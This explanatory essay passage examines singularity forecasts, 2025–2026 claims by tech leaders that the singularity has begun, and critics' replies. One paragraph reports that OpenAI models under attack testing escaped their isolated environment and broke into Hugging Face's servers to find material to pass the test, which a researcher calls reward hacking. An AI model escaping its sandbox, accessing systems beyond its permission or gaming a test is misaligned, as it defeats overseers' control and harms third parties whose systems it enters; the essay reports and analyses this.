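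Understanding AI raises the doubt most relevant to the singularity, that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This doubt is decades old. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Yudkowsky answers that the methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The two sides could settle this without a philosophical argument by naming the tasks now and seeing whether AI can do them.

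The evidence condition remains open. If Tao was right, the hypothesis was a test of the ability to create new mathematics, and nobody can say whether Claude created any until number theorists have extracted the ideas. Dismissing the test would be a correction if they find an enormous assembly of known techniques, but an evasion if they find a new branch of mathematics.

### Forecasts and what became of them

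The complaint about dates predates most of the forecasts. When Vinge made his thirty-year forecast in 1993, he acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. He therefore named actual years, so that his "thirty years" couldn't move later as time passed.

| Forecast | What it said | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1964 | Ultraintelligent machine probably within the twentieth century | Missed |
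| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power of a human brain in a supercomputer by 2010 | Power arrived early; human-level intelligence did not come with it |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots as intelligent as people by 2040 | Not yet due |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means of creating superhuman intelligence within 30 years; a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Nothing clearly superhuman by 2023; the 2030 limit is not yet due |
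| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity by 2045 | Not yet due; he repeated both dates in 2024 |
| AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers | Even chance that machines beat people at every task by 2061 (2016 survey), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) | Moved earlier |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 2050s when the question was new in 2020, early 2030s in 2023, October 2032 in July 2026 | Moved earlier, then held |
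| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 2040 in early 2022, about 2026 in 2023, August 2028 in July 2026 | Moved earlier, then slipped |

Moravec's forecast was right about computing power, which can be measured, but it still failed. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second. Japan's Earth Simulator could do more than three times that many in 2002, eight years before his forecast date, but it was used to model the climate. He had assumed that once the hardware existed, the software would soon follow.

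Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested Platt's complaint on a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They went through 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were no more consistent with one another than amateurs' dates, and they looked much like the dates in predictions that had already failed.

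Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the forecaster's likely lifespan and found no sign of a cluster just before death. This counts against the popular explanation that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala thought 15 to 25 years might appeal to forecasters because it is close enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong. Their sample is limited to people who chose to publish a date, so it leaves out most researchers who thought the question hopeless.

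### Which dates moved which way

Moravec's expected wait grew from 22 years in 1988, when he forecast 2010, to 41 years in 1999, when he forecast 2040, although the two forecasts are about different things. If forecasters only pushed the date back as it approached, the wait would stay about the same.

Surveys of AI researchers show the opposite of what the critics describe. The researchers expected a wait of 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. From 2016 to 2022, the wait shortened mainly because time passed, and the expected date hardly moved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier.

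But the surveys are too crude to support exact dates. In 2023 the organisers also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so this question and the one about tasks should have similar answers, but the researchers' answers were 69 years apart.

Among current forecasts, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI comes closest to Platt's pattern. In 2023 its forecasters expected a wait of about three years, and in July 2026 they still expected about two. This may be partly because a single system has to meet several conditions, one of which refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. Outdated conditions can push the forecast date back even while the technology keeps improving.

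Unlike others, Kurzweil has not moved his dates, which makes them easy to refute. His record on nearer predictions should reduce confidence in those dates. Armstrong had volunteers rate the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged fewer than half of those for 2009 correct and more than half of those for 2019 plainly wrong. Many of the failed forecasts described changes he expected too soon, such as everyday use of computer displays built into glasses. His bet with Kapor will test the 2029 date under rules that neither man can now change.

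Forecasts can also be much too late. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July 2026, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in 2035. He adds that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told the news agency AFP that he "did not see this coming at all".

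Within days, traders had moved the other way on P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's problems. It is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The market's chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent had been too low but called the new price an overreaction.

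## Who says the singularity has begun, and what they mean

From June 2025, several people who run technology companies stopped predicting the singularity and announced that it had begun, or almost had. Most said so in a sentence or two, on a podcast, in a social media post or in a letter to investors, and few explained which kind of singularity they meant.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest meaning |
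|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "the takeoff has started" | Intelligence explosion, at an early stage |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | We have entered the singularity | Unclear |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear, but still ahead |
| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear |
| 25 July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Intelligence explosion, going by his essay |
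| 19 August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | 1 January was the "beginning of the singularity" | Accelerating change |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating change |
| 22 November 2026 | Elon Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Prediction horizon, in Vinge's version |
| 22 November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | Superintelligence is arriving | Intelligence explosion, still ahead |

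### The declarations one by one

Altman (2025) gave the fullest account in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that scientists were already using AI to do AI research faster, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that this wasn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without people. He also described two slower loops: income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots.

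On the *Relentless* podcast thirteen months later, he left out the qualifications. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Journalists had to supply the meaning. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* defined the word as the point where AI overtakes human intelligence and then improves at a rate people can't easily predict or control. A machine well below human level could meet the first definition but not the second.

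Musk has made the announcement most often. Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* mentions his post from January 2026, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reproduces the one from July. He hints at what he means only in his November post, which ties the Singularity to superintelligence, as Vinge did. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he wrote that post in reply to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, two days after Alpöge released his proof, and he neither named a model nor gave evidence.

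Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his complaint that no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Those taxis work only in areas their operators have chosen, so LeCun's example is still evidence against the claim that machines surpass people at everything. An intelligence explosion would not require that, since an AI could design a better AI without being able to drive.

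Hassabis was more careful. Shivam reports that he called today's AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he was placing the singularity in the future under any of the three meanings.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, often appears in lists of these declarations, but he made a different claim. On 23 March 2026, he said he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. He can believe that without believing in a runaway. The Week reports that he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

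The payments company Stripe gave the most precise date. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, first reported a letter to investors from the Collison brothers, who founded the company, and a third executive. Patrick Collison had been counting the days for months. He opened a conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", which makes 1 January day 1 (The Blaze, *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year*, 2026).

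In their letter, the executives conceded that the term is vague and perhaps overused. Their evidence was a break in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the number of new companies. That is a claim about accelerating change, which economists can check. But the number of new companies can rise for other reasons. US business applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, during the pandemic. The executives also described a world that is getting harder to predict, which resembles the idea of a prediction horizon but doesn't involve superhuman minds.

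Clark gave a lecture in Bangkok during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the loop he had in mind. Better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these improvements make it possible to build better AI. He expected science as a whole to speed up.

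He illustrated this with an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which annual US output rises 43 per cent, from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion, by 2030. That is about 9.4 per cent a year for four years. The US economy has grown faster than that only in exceptional times, such as the Second World War. Yet the scenario's growth rate is less than half the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

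In May, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) had reported Clark's suggestion that AI might be able to develop its own successors, the decisive step of an intelligence explosion, by the end of 2028. The two statements are consistent if "here" refers to accelerating change rather than that step.

Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also put the explosion in the future, but not far off. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes his view that models will be able "to automate all of AI research". Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) gives his reasoning that the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than AI research, so a model that can help prove it can also automate AI research. This assumes that the two kinds of work differ only in difficulty. But software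 can check each step of a proof, while an AI researcher often has to pay for a training run to find out whether an idea works. Claude also had a mathematician choosing the direction.

People outside the companies also say the singularity has begun. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of it to build better AI. He says the word "singularity" was "always about" this loop, which is roughly Good's idea but not Vinge's.

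One of Bauschard's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether the loop has closed. In October, OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices, which is most of what a computer does when it runs a language model. With the method taught in schools, doubling the size of the matrices takes 8 times as much work. The proof lowers the best figure known in theory from about 5.2 times to about 4.8. Engineers have never used the methods behind the previous record, because their overheads are so large that they would save time only on impossibly big matrices. Unless the new method is far more practical, it won't make AI cheaper to train.

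### What researchers answered

After Altman's podcast, *Business Insider* asked several researchers whether he was right, and Shivam relays their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said no and doubted that Altman believed it himself. Only a month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That forecast is hard to reconcile with his podcast claim if he meant that an intelligence explosion is already under way, but it fits if he meant only that the early stages had begun, as he wrote in the essay.

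Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He doesn't count accelerating change as the singularity, so his disagreement with someone like Clark is partly about what the word means. They could accept the same forecast for science over the next five years and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

Other critics objected that AI has no goals of its own, but none of the three meanings requires it to. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything" and take their purposes from people. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, thought a real singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Good's machine doesn't have to do either. Good hoped it would be docile, and a machine that designs better machines because its owners tell it to would still start an intelligence explosion.

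James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, was the only one in the group to agree with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face breach, from which he concluded that AI had "slipped from our control". In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days.

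The breach was a failure of control, which can happen without great intelligence. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program spread across the early Internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, described the models' behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The models were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. The breach is therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, though it strongly suggests that a company can lose control of a machine long before one starts.

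Bostrom questioned whether anyone could tell that the singularity had begun. He compared it to falling into a large black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and can never return, but notices nothing unusual at the time. Runaway improvement in AI could be similarly hard to notice at first. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 0.95 further improvements of the same size. After five rounds, the total gain is about 4.5 times the first one. If the average is 1.05, the total is about 5.5 times, a difference that researchers could easily miss. After 50 rounds, the totals are about 18 and 209 times the first gain.

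This is as much a problem for people who announce the singularity as for people who deny it. If the crossing feels like nothing, Altman's impression of having passed the event horizon is very weak evidence that we have. A traveller who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is. The closest equivalent for AI is the strength of the feedback in AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 0.6, with an uncertainty range that includes a runaway. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models don't keep learning from their work.

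Many people inside the companies also wrote as if runaway AI progress were still to come. In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could keep up with.

### Whether anyone has defined the term

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus says that none of the speakers has explained what they mean, and that Altman's essay is self-contradictory and "never defines the term". He is right about the definition. Altman uses "singularity" only twice outside the title, once to say that wonders become routine and once to say that the singularity happens "bit by bit". Both sentences describe how the singularity would feel rather than what it is.

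The charge of self-contradiction is harder to support, because Altman's two statements about the 2030s concern different things. He writes that the decade may not be wildly different, in that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the next paragraph he writes that it probably will be wildly different, because he expects intelligence and energy to become abundant.

A more serious inconsistency in the essay is that Altman writes that humanity is past the event horizon, then forecasts systems with "novel insights" for 2026 and, possibly, useful robots for 2027. The first forecast has held up well. If people can still correctly forecast AI a year ahead, they haven't crossed a horizon beyond which nobody can see. Fortune (2025) interpreted the phrase as the point where AI begins to improve itself, which replaces Vinge's limit on prediction with Good's mechanism of self-improvement.

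Even without a definition, critics can test Altman's description of that mechanism by measuring how much AI contributes to AI research and whether that contribution is self-reinforcing. The Collisons and Clark, who spoke after Marcus wrote, also gave some idea of what they meant. Marcus's charge fits Musk best. Marcus points out that Musk has talked this way since at least 2017, so Musk's announcements in January, July and November 2026 can't all have been prompted by the same news.

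Marcus tests current AI against several definitions of the singularity and finds that it meets none of them. People haven't merged with machines, they can still predict some way ahead, and no AI can do everything an expert can. He also argues that technology hasn't escaped human control, because we could still switch it off. That would be a good answer to Barrat, but an intelligence explosion could begin in a data centre that has a working off switch. Marcus also observes that some employers are rehiring people they had replaced with AI. This is evidence against a transformed economy, but it is little evidence of what is happening inside an AI laboratory.

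### Can a singularity be gentle?

The older writers had already allowed for a gradual singularity. Kurzweil defined his as a period, and Vinge's soft takeoff lasts years, during which people might argue about whether it has started. There is also good reason to expect a gradual one. Chip factories, power stations and training runs all take time, so an intelligence explosion would probably begin slowly even if the feedback were strong. The industrial revolution had no clear first day either. On this view, Altman has corrected a misleading picture of a singularity that transforms the world overnight.

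The argument that he has abandoned the concept starts with his description of exponential progress, which he writes "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so the description was as true in 1985 as in 2025 and can't be a reason to think that a takeoff started recently. Vinge complained that von Neumann seemed to be describing normal progress, and Vinge would have the same complaint about a smooth exponential curve that people find "impressive but manageable".

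If the word "singularity" covers all rapid progress, no observation could show that a singularity hasn't begun. Fortune stretched the term a long way in its November 2026 package, "Welcome to the Singularity", which covered whether AI can be morally good, whether people should merge their brains with it and whether it will become conscious. None of the term's three meanings depends on consciousness or moral goodness.

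Both cases are right about part of the essay, because "gradual" can describe either the speed of the change or its size. If superhuman minds arrive over twenty years instead of a weekend, the result is still a singularity by Vinge's definition. If AI only makes people two or three times as productive, it isn't one, however long the improvement lasts. Altman clearly expects superintelligence, so his essay mostly corrects the timing. Saying we are already "in the singularity" goes further and treats the early part of the curve as the event itself.

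"Gentle" also suggests that the change will be harmless, which doesn't follow from its being slow, just as a slow rise in sea level can still flood a city. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!, 2025) observes that Altman starts trying to persuade readers in the title. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, praised Altman for publishing his views but accused him of telling readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. Altman does say that companies have to solve the problem of making AI do what people really want. In his last line he hopes that progress will be "uneventful", but he doesn't explain why it would be if they fail.

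### Religion, ideology and promotion

Some critics think the word "singularity" itself misleads, so they don't ask whether it has begun. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, argued in a 2010 *New York Times* essay, "The First Church of Robotics", that engineers had created a new religion, which offers life after death through mind uploading. He worried that people who believe in thinking machines lower their view of themselves to match. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science writer Horgan recalls once laughing at the singularity as a harmless "cult for techies". He now takes it seriously, partly because of ChatGPT and partly because some of the world's richest and most powerful men believe in a version of it.

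Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that because prophecies about AI resemble older ones, with chaos followed by paradise, the warnings matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as guidance for lawmakers. But people also used religious language about the atomic bomb, which was a working weapon. Robert Oppenheimer said that the first test reminded him of a line of Hindu scripture. The resemblance may explain why the idea attracts people and why failed dates don't discourage them, but it can't show that a particular mechanism won't work.

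In "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group belief in the singularity with six related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group's ideals to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that these ideals drive the race to build AGI. They would rather have engineers build systems with a clearly defined purpose, because nobody can properly test the safety of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

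Defenders can reply that an idea's origins don't determine whether it's true, and many people who expect an intelligence explosion reject eugenics and want to prevent the explosion. But much of Gebru and Torres's argument is about what companies should build and who gets to decide, and those questions remain even if every forecast in the table is right.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, treat such talk mainly as salesmanship. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both make the products seem more powerful than they are. Some of the declarations fit this view. Mint noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke. Stripe told its investors that the singularity appeared to be helping its business, and confirmed at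 the same time that it was buying the AI company OpenRouter. Hoque makes the same point about Altman in his title, *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*.

Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. Rejecting claims because of motives would also mean rejecting both sides, since the doubters have interests too. LeCun, for example, has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models.

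A speaker's motives affect how much a bare statement is worth as evidence. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 10 per cent chance of having begun, and thinks a chief executive would be 90 per cent likely to announce it if it had begun and 60 per cent likely if it hadn't. The announcement should raise their estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the executive would announce it in either case, the announcement provides no evidence. A measurement that outsiders can repeat doesn't lose value in this way, though companies still choose which measurements to publish.
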